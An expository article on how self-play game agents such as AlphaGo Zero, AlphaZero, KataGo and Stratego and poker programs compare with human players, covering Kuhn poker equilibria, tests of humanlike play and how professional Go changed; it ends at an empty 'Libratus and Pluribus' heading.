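# When self-trained AI agents play like people and when they do not

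## Self-play and how to tell humanlike from alien play

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training a program to play a game against or alongside copies or earlier versions of itself. Self-play belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned through self-play in the 1950s. Since 2016, programs trained largely or wholly by self-play have overtaken the best human players at Go, poker and Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces.

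Programs trained by self-play sometimes play like people. Poker programs learn to bluff without seeing any hands played by people, and Go programs that never saw a human game rediscover corner sequences that professionals have played for generations. At other times, the programs make moves that strong players would not have considered, cannot explain afterwards, or cannot work with when the program is their teammate. Humanlike and alien are two ends of one scale, and an agent's place on it can depend on how it is measured.

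### The loop

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to follow by hand. The deck is a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player passes or bets one chip. If the first player bets, the second either calls, by matching the chip and comparing cards, or folds and gives up the pot. If the first player passes, the second can also pass, and the higher card wins. Otherwise the second player bets one chip, and the first must call or fold.

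In self-play, one program plays both seats, starting with every decision set to a coin flip. It plays many thousands of hands against itself and records what each choice earned on average with each card. It then makes the choices that earned more slightly more likely and repeats the process with the new probabilities.

In the first round, a first player who bets with the Jack loses half a chip on average, because an opponent who plays at random folds half the time, even with a King. Passing with the Jack loses one and a quarter. So the program starts to bluff with its worst card, though nobody has told it what a bluff is. The second player finds that calling a bet with the Queen breaks even while folding loses a chip, so it begins to call. Once it always calls with a Queen or a King, a bluff loses two chips and giving up loses only one, so the first player stops bluffing. But then the first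 player bets only with the King, so the second player does better to fold the Queen, and bluffing with the Jack is again better than passing.

Without damping, the program can keep cycling through the same strategies. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe undamped learning in games with hidden cards or pieces as cyclical, divergent or even chaotic. Their Stratego program, Ataraxos, damps the cycling by making large changes early in training and small ones later, and by using a pull towards random play that weakens as training goes on. Other methods average the program's behaviour over all rounds of training.

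AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from the company DeepMind, runs the same four steps on a larger scale. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, start with a neural network whose weights are random. Given a board position, the network puts out two things: a probability for each move, *p*, and an estimate of who will win, *v*. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network, and the share of simulations that went through each move gives a second, usually better set of probabilities, π. The program picks its move from π and plays on to the end, where the rules give the result *z*, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

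(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the network's forecast towards the game's actual result. The second pulls its move probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and the last keeps the weights small. Every so often, a new version plays 400 games against the current best one and replaces it after winning more than 55% of them. In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself. AlphaZero, its successor for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, drops the 400-game trial and keeps updating one network.

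Learning "from scratch" still starts with some built-in knowledge. Silver and colleagues list the rules, a scoring method, a network shaped to the grid of the board, and the fact that a Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected. None of this is strategy, and the training uses no human games. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) present the absence of human games as the method's great advantage, since the limits of human knowledge no longer constrain the program. It also makes such programs useful as evidence. If a program that has never seen people play ends up playing as they do, it did not copy them, so the explanation has to lie in the game or in how its designers set up the learning.

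### A guaranteed result, not a style

Kuhn poker is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. It also has hidden information, meaning that some relevant facts, here the cards, are known only to some of the players. Chess and Go have no hidden information, because both players see the whole board. Hidden information gives players a reason to act at random. A player who always bets with a King and never with a Jack reveals the King with each bet. A mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, makes the player's card harder to infer.

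Kuhn poker has an equilibrium at which the circling would stop, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing theirs alone. To find part of it, suppose the first player bets with the King with probability γ and with the Jack with probability α. An opponent who holds the Queen and calls wins two chips from a Jack and loses two to a King, while folding loses one chip either way. Calling and folding are equally good when 2α − 2γ = −(α + γ), or α = γ/3, which means one bluff with the Jack for every three bets with the King.

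In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed an average result no worse than a fixed number, the value of the game, against any opponent. This is because no reply earns the opponent more than their own equilibrium strategy would, and one player's gain is the other's loss. The guarantee does not carry over to games with more players or shared goals, where strategies from different equilibria can be incompatible. Self-play programs for large games only approximate an equilibrium, though most aim for one.

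The guarantee covers only the result, not the style of play. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) sets out Kuhn's full solution, in which the first player's strategy depends on a parameter γ that can take any value from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 the first player never opens with a bet, even with the King, and never bluffs. At γ = 1 the first player always bets the King, bluffs with one Jack in three, and calls twice as often with the Queen. An observer would call the first strategy timid and the second aggressive, but both lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which is the best result the first player can guarantee. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, and it requires bluffing with one Jack in three after a pass.

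Competition drives out only strategies that lose, so two isolated groups could settle on opposite ends of the range of equilibrium strategies in Kuhn poker, and neither would have a reason to change. This limits an otherwise good argument in *Self-Play By Analogy*, a forum post about language models that compares self-play to a group of people cut off from everyone else. The argument is that after a year alone with tic-tac-toe, the group would play exactly as everyone else does, because clear rules and a clear way to win drive out inferior strategies. The same group left alone with a language would drift into a dialect, since nothing penalises the drift.

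Chess may have the same slack on a huge scale. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, mention the common belief that perfect play leads to a draw. If so, all moves that preserve the draw are equally good by the standard of equilibrium, and a program's preference among them comes from the search, the training method, or luck.

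Unlike a program trained only against itself, human experts also have a reason to depart from equilibrium play. In Kuhn poker, a first player who uses an equilibrium strategy loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand to any opponent who avoids obvious blunders, however badly that opponent bluffs or calls. To do better, the player has to find and exploit the opponent's habits. Hoehn and colleagues found that even in this three-card game, their faster learning method needed about 200 hands to come close to the most profitable counter-strategy. A good human player who looks for weaknesses may be as hard to beat as an equilibrium program and still play quite differently.

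### Four tests

So we can't tell from an agent's strength whether its play will look human. Researchers and players have used four other tests, often without distinguishing between them: whether experts can name the agent's plan (recognition), whether a model of human play predicts its moves (prediction), whether it does well among people (compatibility), and whether people can learn why its play works (explanation).

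To judge whether an agent plays like a person, researchers usually rely on strong players to review its games and comment on them. If the game has a catalogue of named patterns, researchers can check the agent's play against that instead, which leaves less room for interpretation. AlphaZero found all twelve of the most popular human chess openings during training and played each of them frequently. AlphaGo Zero also found standard corner sequences, but it later preferred variations that professionals did not know, so the result depends partly on the stage of training at which researchers check. A catalogue also covers only the parts of a game that people have named, mostly openings.

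Expert commentary can mislead because experts are very good at finding reasons for moves. In the first game of the 1997 match between Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, and IBM's computer Deep Blue, the computer made a rook move with no evident point late in a lost position. As the story is usually told, Kasparov and his team decided that it must have looked far enough ahead to see that every alternative lost. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, later attributed the move to a bug that had made the program choose at random. Deep Blue did not learn by self-play, but experts can make the same kind of mistake with self-trained agents and see a human plan in alien play.

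Humanlike play can also be measured without a judge, by counting how often a program chooses the move a person made. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) did this for various programs, using positions from games on the website Lichess, about half a million for each of nine bands of playing strength. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, matched at most 46% of the human moves. Maia, a set of networks with a similar design that learned from human games, reached 52.9%. Commentators had remarked on how human the chess of AlphaZero and Leela looked, but this style of play did noticeably worse when tested on predicting human moves than when judged by eye.

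It is hard to tell from the two percentages how much worse Leela is at matching human moves. No program gets near 100%, because two people of equal strength will often choose different moves in the same position. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human chess moves, and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that it matches 57.1% of them. Leela's 46% looks less strange beside that figure. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also compared the programs with one another. The Maia network trained on their strongest band of players agreed with the strongest version of Leela in 63% of positions, more often than it agreed with people. This is probably because people make mistakes and have individual habits, while each program gives only its top choice. A model's score at predicting a program's moves is therefore informative only when compared with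 its score at predicting people's moves.

The count can mislead in other ways. It rises with playing strength, since many good moves are obvious ones, such as taking back a piece. An early, weak version of Leela matched 26.3% of human moves at best, compared with 46% for the strongest. Both chess studies leave out the first moves of each game, which players memorise, and moves made when players were short of time. The positions also come from games between people, whereas an agent choosing its own moves may steer towards positions that people rarely reach.

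After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network chose the same move as a human professional in 49.0% of Go positions. A larger network reached 51.3% after forty days, compared with 54.3% for a network trained on human games. Silver and colleagues took this as a hint that the program's strategy was qualitatively different from human play, but a gap of three to five percentage points is weak evidence for that. The self-taught player's win over the human-trained one within a day of training is better evidence, because its advantage cannot have come from agreeing with professionals more often.

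Matching single moves does not work when good play is random. If the second player in Kuhn poker bluffs with a Jack exactly one time in three, even a forecaster that knows the probabilities perfectly will be wrong a third of the time. For such games, it makes more sense to compare how often the agent bluffs in a given spot with how often people do.

A compatibility test measures how well an agent does when it plays against people or alongside them, by its wins or the team's score. When human players are hard to find, researchers can use cross-play instead, in which the agent plays with partners or opponents it did not train with. In a two-player zero-sum game, this test reveals almost nothing about whether the agent plays like a person, because a strategy close to equilibrium does well against everybody. The Stratego program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's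 history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws, and then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Yet Sokota and colleagues, who built the program, name humans as an example of opponents who play very differently from its networks. This remark is not a measurement. It explains a precaution they took in training, which was meant to help the part of the system that guesses hidden pieces cope with the unfamiliar positions such opponents bring about.

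The test is informative when success depends on other people cooperating, as in a team or a game of shifting alliances. In such games, an agent may play very well with its copies but poorly with humans who follow a different convention. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if the others follow it too. A bad result can still mean that the agent is simply weak, and a good one may be due more to the humans, who notice the agent's habits and adapt to them.

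Explanation is the most demanding test for both the agent and the people studying it. The natural way to measure it is to show players some of the agent's decisions with the reasons, then see whether they do better in positions they have not met before. The positions must be new because people can memorise a strong move without understanding it. The rule of one bluff for every three honest bets passes easily, because the reason takes a line of algebra and the same reasoning works for other bet sizes. A chess program's output often does worse. It may consist of long sequences of moves showing why each alternative fails, and a reader can check them all without learning anything to use in the next game. Commentators may then supply a reason of their own, which can repeat the error in the Deep Blue story. A failed lesson is also only weak evidence that the agent's decisions can't be explained,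 since a better teacher might have succeeded.

Play can also be hard to predict but easy to explain. Most card players would be surprised to see a first player in Kuhn poker always pass with the King, but a few sentences can explain why this doesn't reduce the player's expected winnings.

### What the main agents learned from

A pass on any of these tests means more for some agents than for others, depending on what went into their training.

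| Agent | Game | Learned from |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | Self-play alone |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi, Go | Self-play alone |
| Libratus (2017) | Two-player poker | Self-play alone, on a simplified version of the game |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player poker | Self-play alone, on a simplified version of the game |
| DeepNash (2022) | Stratego | Self-play alone |
| Ataraxos (2025) | Stratego | Self-play alone |
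| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | Human games, then self-play held close to them |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 | Self-play with hand-written rewards |
| DORA (2021) | Diplomacy without messages | Self-play alone |
| Cicero (2022) | Diplomacy with messages | Human games and messages, then self-play held close to human play |

AlphaStar and Cicero both began by imitating people, and later training penalised them for drifting away from human play, so when they use a strategy that people recognise, imitation may be the whole explanation. OpenAI Five started from random play, but its designers rewarded it during the game for things such as gold and kills, which human players already knew were valuable, so those rewards may partly explain a plan that looks familiar.

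Human data can explain why AlphaStar resembles a human player, but not why it departs from human play after starting with it. Departures in AlphaStar and Cicero are therefore still good evidence about what their games reward. For resemblance, most of the evidence comes from agents that learned from self-play alone.

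## Full information: chess and Go

Chess and Go players have recorded their games for centuries, so researchers can compare human play with the games that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero played against themselves. Because both players see the whole board, a program can look for the best move without having to disguise it.

### Search and the single best move

Both programs choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest value of

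Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average forecast from earlier simulations that went through the move, and n is the number of those simulations. P is the probability the network gives the move, N is the number of simulations through all moves from that position, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network forecasts the result there, and the search updates Q for every move along the way. The second term favours moves that have a high P and that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as n grows, so after many simulations the choice depends mainly on Q.

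Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B a probability of 5%. On a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, the positions that follow A are worth 0.1 and those that follow B are worth 0.3. With c set to 1, roughly the first twenty simulations go through A. The search then tries B, finds that its forecast is better and keeps returning to it. After 1,600 simulations, more than nine in ten have gone through B.

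Search makes play much stronger. When Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search, it always played the move it rated most probable and reached an Elo rating of 3,055. With search, it reached 5,185. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about three games in four.

This kind of search works so well because both players have full information. Chess and Go have no hidden cards, so a player could in principle work out the value of a position under best play backwards from the end of the game. In Kuhn poker, by contrast, the value of a bet with the Jack depends on how often the same player bets with the King. At every turn in chess or Go, at least one move does as well as any random mixture of moves, because the opponent sees the move before replying and randomness hides nothing. AlphaGo Zero still uses randomness in training so that its games cover a variety of positions.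 For the first 30 moves of each self-play game, it picks moves with probabilities proportional to their simulation counts. It also mixes noise into the network's probabilities. In test games, it plays the move with the most simulations.

The best move still depends on the reward, and a program's reward can make its play look alien to people. AlphaGo Zero's training result *z* records only who won, so a win by half a point is worth as much as a win by fifty. Programs of this kind can give away points when they are ahead, which looks slack to human players, who judge a game by counting points. In *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse tells the game designer Lantz that KataGo, an open-source Go program that also estimates the margin in points, no longer plays this way, and that players found it more useful to learn from.

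### What AlphaGo Zero found, and in what order

A Go program can open the game in many ways that people rarely or never do. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, counts 16,902 possible ways to play the first two moves, allowing for symmetry. In more than 118,000 recorded games since 1600, people used only 256 of them, and eight account for 90% of the games. A program that chose its first moves at random would therefore rarely open as people do.

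AlphaGo Zero often ended up playing like people. Silver and colleagues published games from three stages of its training. After three hours it greedily tried to capture stones, as beginners do. After 19 hours it handled influence, territory and "life and death", which is whether a group of stones can permanently escape capture. After 70 hours it played a balanced game with several battles at once, which White won by half a point.

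The best-documented overlap is in joseki, the standard sequences played in the corners, where a few stones can enclose territory. Silver and colleagues show five joseki from professional play and the hour at which each first appeared in self-play. A first appearance is weak evidence, because a program that plays millions of games with added noise will play many short sequences by chance, so how often it played them is better evidence. At ten hours, its most frequent corner sequence included a weak move. At 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, a sequence professionals also play, in which a player places a stone three lines from both edges, underneath an opponent's corner stone. The program later found a variation that was new to professionals and played that more often.

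AlphaGo Zero also learned Go concepts in a different order than people do. Beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a stone, the other keeps extending it, and the chase zigzags across the board until it hits the edge or a friendly stone. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in its training, which surprised its builders. This is probably because a person learns the pattern as a rule, "keep going and see what is in the way", and can apply it over any distance. The program had to learn from results that a stone on the far side of the board can decide a fight in one corner, and its search would have to follow dozens of moves to reach that stone.

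AlphaGo Zero's network matched slightly fewer professional moves than a network trained on human games, but this is weaker evidence about style than it seems, because the human-trained network learned from games on KGS, an online server, which Silver and colleagues describe as amateur games. It predicted 60.4% of moves in new games from that server but only 54.3% in professional games. A network trained on professional games might have done better and widened the gap. The self-taught network was also better at forecasting who would win professional games, according to the table of errors (a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207), although a sentence in the same manuscript gives the opposite result. If the table is right, the self-taught network judged the professionals' positions more accurately even though it predicted their moves less well. But the human-trained network had little chance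 to learn about results, because its training gave them only a hundredth of the usual weight.

AlphaGo Zero did not need human games to become strong. AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games and some hand-built features, beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89 games to 11.

### AlphaZero's openings and two verdicts on its style

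AlphaZero rediscovered twelve popular chess openings, the ones that people had played more than 100,000 times each in the online database that Silver and colleagues used. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), training began with a million positions from random games, and after every 1,000 training steps the latest network took over playing new games. AlphaZero began to play familiar openings more often after about 25,000 steps. By 60,000 steps it had adopted the basic opening moves, and it spent the rest of the training refining what came after them.

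That is early compared with the run that Silver and colleagues describe, in which AlphaZero needed about 300,000 of its 700,000 steps to overtake Stockfish, then a leading conventional chess program. If the two runs are comparable, the common human openings appeared well before the program was superhuman. The exact timing depends on settings such as how often a new network replaces the old one, but the early appearance of these openings suggests that the first moves of chess are a fairly easy problem that people had largely solved. White has only twenty legal first moves, and many of them do little to bring pieces out or contest the centre.

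Strong players disagreed about the rest of AlphaZero's play. Peter Heine Nielsen, a Danish grandmaster and the coach of the then world champion Magnus Carlsen, told the BBC in December 2017 that he had always wondered what it would be like if a superior species landed on earth and showed us how it plays chess, and that now he felt he knew. A year later, in an editorial for the journal *Science*, Garry Kasparov was pleased to find that AlphaZero had a dynamic style much like his own, putting active pieces ahead of material and playing for positions that looked risky and aggressive to him. He wrote that other programs reflect the priorities and prejudices of their programmers, but that AlphaZero's style reflects the truth because it programs itself.

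The remarks conflict less than they seem to. Nielsen was reacting to the overall level of play, and a superior species could well play attacking chess. Kasparov was describing a type of plan, giving up material for activity, that strong attacking players had used for generations. Of the four tests, his comment is evidence of recognition. It doesn't mean that he could have predicted the moves, and Leela Chess Zero, which uses AlphaZero's method, matched fewer than half of human moves. Both men could also compare AlphaZero with decades of conventional chess programs. A program that sacrifices pawns for long-term pressure looks human next to those programs, but may not when compared with a database of human games.

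The famous games may also have exaggerated the style. AlphaZero won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish and lost none, but the blog post *truth from zero* (2017) lists complaints about the match conditions. Stockfish had one minute for every move, whether obvious or critical, very little memory for its number of processors, and neither its opening book nor its tables of perfect endgame play. It still drew the other 72 games. A better-equipped opponent might have stopped some of the attacks people remember. Kasparov's claim about truth goes further than the evidence. If chess is a draw with best play, many styles are compatible with the truth, including AlphaZero's.

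### Move 37

The best-known example of alien play came from AlphaGo, a program that had learned from people. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo first learned how people play from thousands of expert games, and then played against versions of itself. One of the program's networks proposed moves and another estimated who was winning.

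On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the side. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Conventional teaching was against pressing from the fifth line because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the fourth. Players normally use the third line to secure territory and the fourth to gain influence over the centre. Professional commentators at first wondered whether the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, said it was not a human move, and then called it beautiful. Lee said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him that "surely, AlphaGo is creative."

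David Silver, who led the project, later looked up the probability AlphaGo had assigned to a person playing that move, and found it was about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo therefore had a reasonable model of human play and departed from it because its search favoured the move. This is the same situation as in the example of the favourite and the outsider, but with a much less likely choice. Human data influenced which moves AlphaGo examined first, but it chose its move by the forecast result alone.

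A low probability under a model of human play doesn't by itself make a move alien. In the fourth game, Lee played a wedge in the centre, move 78, which people called inspired. It turned the game around and brought him his only win. AlphaGo had also given that move a probability of about one in ten thousand. Any model of what players usually do will rate the best moves of great players as unlikely, so prediction has to be tested over thousands of ordinary moves.

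Other departures were easier to copy. In January 2017 Master played the 3-3 invasion within the first few moves of its games. Players had known the sequence for generations but kept it for later, because early in the game it gives the opponent a strong wall facing an empty board. The World of Chinese's *the alpha and omega of go* (2017) reports that viewers gasped that May when Ke Jie, then the world's top player, took a 3-3 point on the seventh move of a game against AlphaGo. AlphaGo was then the only player known for using it as an opening gambit. Whether the move counts as humanlike therefore depends on whether the comparison considers its timing as well as the sequence.

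### How professionals changed

Professional Go players' moves improved after 2016, at least as measured by a strong program. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) took the first 60 moves of professional games from 1950 to 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in all, and had KataGo choose its own move in each position. They scored each human move as 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between KataGo's estimated chance of winning after its own move and after the human's. To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found earlier in the database. The earlier this move came, the more novel the game.

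The quality of players' moves had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong Go programs in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier, and the two changes were connected. Before, the first move to leave a known sequence was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, these moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points.

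Players might simply have memorised what the programs do, and Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had also improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, where memory should help little because 99% of games have left the record by move 21. Quality had improved there too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line, and these were better as well.
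- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that copied ideas would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests rule out the copying of whole sequences, but they are less convincing against partial copying. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice can still be its second, or the first choice of another program the player studied. The program used to evaluate the moves also came from the same family as the programs players learned from, so "better" partly means "closer to how these programs evaluate positions". Because the programs reached everybody at about the same time, there is no group of professionals without them to compare with. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Marc Lanctot, one of AlphaGo's developers, credits the improvement to the programs' creative moves. That is plausible, but Shin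 and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the better play.

The break looks smaller in studies that cover a longer period. Beheim measured the yearly change in the distribution of the first two moves. It spiked in 2018 and has since fallen back to its level before AlphaGo, and moves three to five show the same pattern. Beheim calls the disruption modest and short-lived, and a few young Japanese professionals had changed openings much more radically in the 1930s. But Beheim measured the speed of change, which would also spike and fall if players had switched to new openings in 2018 and kept them. The measurements also cover only the first five moves, so they wouldn't include an early 3-3 invasion on the seventh.

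Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied whole games instead of openings. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network and used KataGo to estimate how strongly an extra stone would affect each pair together. From these links they calculated a number they call tension, which is high when one move can affect many parts of the board at once. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension rose to slightly below the level of Leela Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaGo Zero's method. General improvement is unlikely to explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Beginners create it by accident, through crowded fights and frequent captures.

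The dates do not fully support the title's claim. Tension was stable until 2007, began to rise around 2008 and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Cerioli and colleagues link the early rise to programs such as Crazy Stone, but the best programs of that time played at the level of strong amateurs, so professionals could learn little from them. Something else must have started the trend, perhaps online play or changes in who was competing. AlphaGo's successors probably accelerated it. The review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) similarly notes that the diversity of openings began to fall before superhuman programs existed, as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones.

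It is also hard to say how closely professionals now follow the programs, because their match rate has to be compared with the rate for players who had no program to copy. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who train daily to reproduce KataGo's moves, and reports that Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, matches the program's choice more than 37% of the time. In a study by Shin and colleagues, about 40% of all moves matched KataGo's choice, though most of the period studied came before such programs existed. The two figures can't be compared directly, because they come from different parts of the game and probably different settings.

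The evidence for convergence is more direct in chess, where strong programs arrived earlier. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that groups of players who had used more computer analysis played a narrower range of openings, with a correlation of −0.59. Players who seek out analysis may differ in other ways, but natural experiments in the same study also suggest convergence. In a survey of chess experts for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had reduced differences in style.

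### Whether play stays alien after people study it

If people start to play more like the programs, the programs will look more human even if they haven't changed. Whether play is humanlike depends on which people it is compared with and when they played. One way to separate changes in people from changes in programs would be to measure how well a single fixed program predicts professional moves from 2015 and from 2025. A higher score for 2025 would mean that professionals had come to play more like the program.

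A match in July 2026 shows how familiar top players have become with these programs. Shin Jinseo won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points at the start. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026) reports in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* that Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. The handicap and the time limits mean that the result doesn't show the two are equal. It is still a strong result, because according to Morse another leading program wins about 90% of its casual, faster games against professionals at the same handicap.

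Shin won partly because he knew how KataGo played. In the second game he steered into one of the longest and most complicated corner sequences in Go, which filled a large part of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He had memorised the correct replies from KataGo itself. In the third game he avoided fights and accepted small losses to keep the position simple, and won by 11.5 points. Lantz sees this as a layer of strategy that KataGo lacks, because Shin could plan around how KataGo chooses its moves, while KataGo had no model of him.

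In the first game, by contrast, KataGo approached a corner from an unusual distance on its first turn, and Shin took this as a sign that the program was in its handicap mode. In that mode KataGo uses a network trained against copies with less search, and it chooses aggressive moves that a weaker opponent will probably answer badly. Such a mode makes sense even with full information, because a player who is losing against best play has no winning move and has to choose based on which mistakes the opponent is likely to make. Morse says that the mode was off. KataGo's slight randomness could in theory have produced the move, but Morse considers that astoundingly unlikely, so the move remains unexplained. Despite ten years of study, Shin responded too cautiously, then too aggressively, and lost.

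People have learned general principles best. According to Morse, players expected to copy the programs' new patterns, but the more useful lesson was that any standard sequence can stop early if another part of the board matters more. A player can apply that idea in positions that no program has analysed, so it would pass the explanation test. People have found it much harder to learn how the programs judge whole positions. Morse thinks that Shin reads sequences at least as well as KataGo did in the match, and that the program's advantage lies in judging which of two complicated positions is a point or two better. It computes that estimate from hundreds of internal quantities, most of which have no human name. Michelle Kim found in a 2026 article for *MIT Technology Review* that even top professionals don't understand all of the programs' moves. One of them says in the article that the program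 seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension" (quoted by the forum user towforce, 2026, in *AI is rewiring how the world’s best Go players think*).

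## Hidden information: poker and Stratego

Unlike chess and Go, poker and Stratego reward players for disguising their cards or pieces. Self-trained programs do this in ways people recognise, such as bluffing and holding back strong pieces, and they also gamble when behind. But how often they do these things, and how much they risk, can go against what human experts advise.

### Why bluffing pays

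Bluffing arises even in a game with a single bet. The pot holds P chips. One player, the bettor, knows whether their hand will win or lose. The opponent's hand ranks between the bettor's two possible hands. The bettor can bet B chips or go straight to comparing cards. After a bet, the opponent can call by matching it or fold and give up the pot.

Suppose that bluffs make up a share x of all bets. An opponent who calls wins P + B from a bluff and loses B to a winning hand, while an opponent who folds wins and loses nothing more. Calling and folding are equally good when

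x(P + B) = (1 − x)B, or x = B / (P + 2B)

If the bettor bluffs less often than this, the opponent should always fold, and winning hands earn only the pot. If the bettor bluffs more often, the opponent should always call, and each bluff loses B.

The same reasoning fixes how often the opponent should call. If the opponent calls a share c of the time, a bluff loses B in those cases and wins P in the others. It breaks even when

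(1 − c)P = cB, or c = P / (P + B)

For a bet the size of the pot, a third of all bets are bluffs, and the opponent calls half the time. In Kuhn poker, where the pot is two chips and the bet is one, the formulas give one bluff for every three honest bets and a call two thirds of the time. Against a bluff with the Jack, the second player reaches that calling rate by always calling with the King and calling with the Queen one time in three.

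Neither formula has a term for nerves, faces or habits. Self-play arrives at these rates because the program plays against copies of itself, which learn when to fold and when to call and so make any other rate unprofitable. A program can therefore learn to bluff without human examples or psychology, and its bluffs alone don't show that it reasons about the opponent's mind. Psychology helps a player win more from a particular opponent than equilibrium play would. For example, if an opponent folds to 60% of pot-sized bets instead of the equilibrium 50%, each bluff earns a fifth of the pot on average.

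At the equilibrium rates, a bluff earns nothing on average. It pays indirectly, because an opponent who has to allow for bluffs will sometimes call a winning hand. How much this is worth depends on the size of the bet:

| Size of bet | Bluffs as a share of bets | How often the opponent calls | Average winnings of a sure winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the pot | 8% | 91% | 1.09 pots |
| Half the pot | 25% | 67% | 1.33 pots |
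| The pot | 33% | 50% | 1.50 pots |
| Twice the pot | 40% | 33% | 1.67 pots |
| Twenty times the pot | 49% | 5% | 1.95 pots |

In this small game, the bettor always does better by betting more, as long as they have enough losing hands to bluff with. Real poker is more complicated because the opponent sometimes holds the better hand, and a huge bet then loses a lot. Still, the table shows why very large bets can make sense with either excellent or worthless hands. Human players rarely bet this way before programs began to beat them.

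### Learning from regret

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built two poker programs, Libratus and Pluribus, which learned by versions of a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, define regret as the gap between what a program earned and what it would have earned by always taking the best single action in hindsight. After T rounds, the total regret is

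R = max over a of Σ (v(a) − v̄) ≤ k√T

In each round, v(a) is what action a would have earned, and v̄ is the average earnings from the program's own mixture of actions. The constant k depends on the game. Total regret can keep growing, but no faster than √T, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. Playing four times as many rounds halves the upper bound on regret per round.

In the first round of self-play at Kuhn poker, when both players act at random, betting with the Jack loses 0.5 chips on average and passing loses 1.25, so choosing between them at random loses 0.875. The program adds 0.375 to its running total for betting and subtracts 0.375 from the one for passing. It then picks actions in proportion to their positive totals, so in the next round it always bluffs with the Jack. When the opponent starts to call more often, the total for passing rises and the program bluffs less.

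Counterfactual regret minimisation keeps separate regret totals for each situation a player can distinguish, such as holding the Queen after the opponent has bet. The strategy may keep cycling from round to round, but in a two-player zero-sum game the average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

The method needs enough memory to store all these totals. According to Perolat and colleagues, researchers have applied it, with compression, to games with up to 10¹⁴ situations. No-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and can bet any amount up to all their chips, has far more. Libratus and Pluribus therefore learned on a simplified game that treats similar hands, and similar bets, as the same.

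### Libratus and Pluribus

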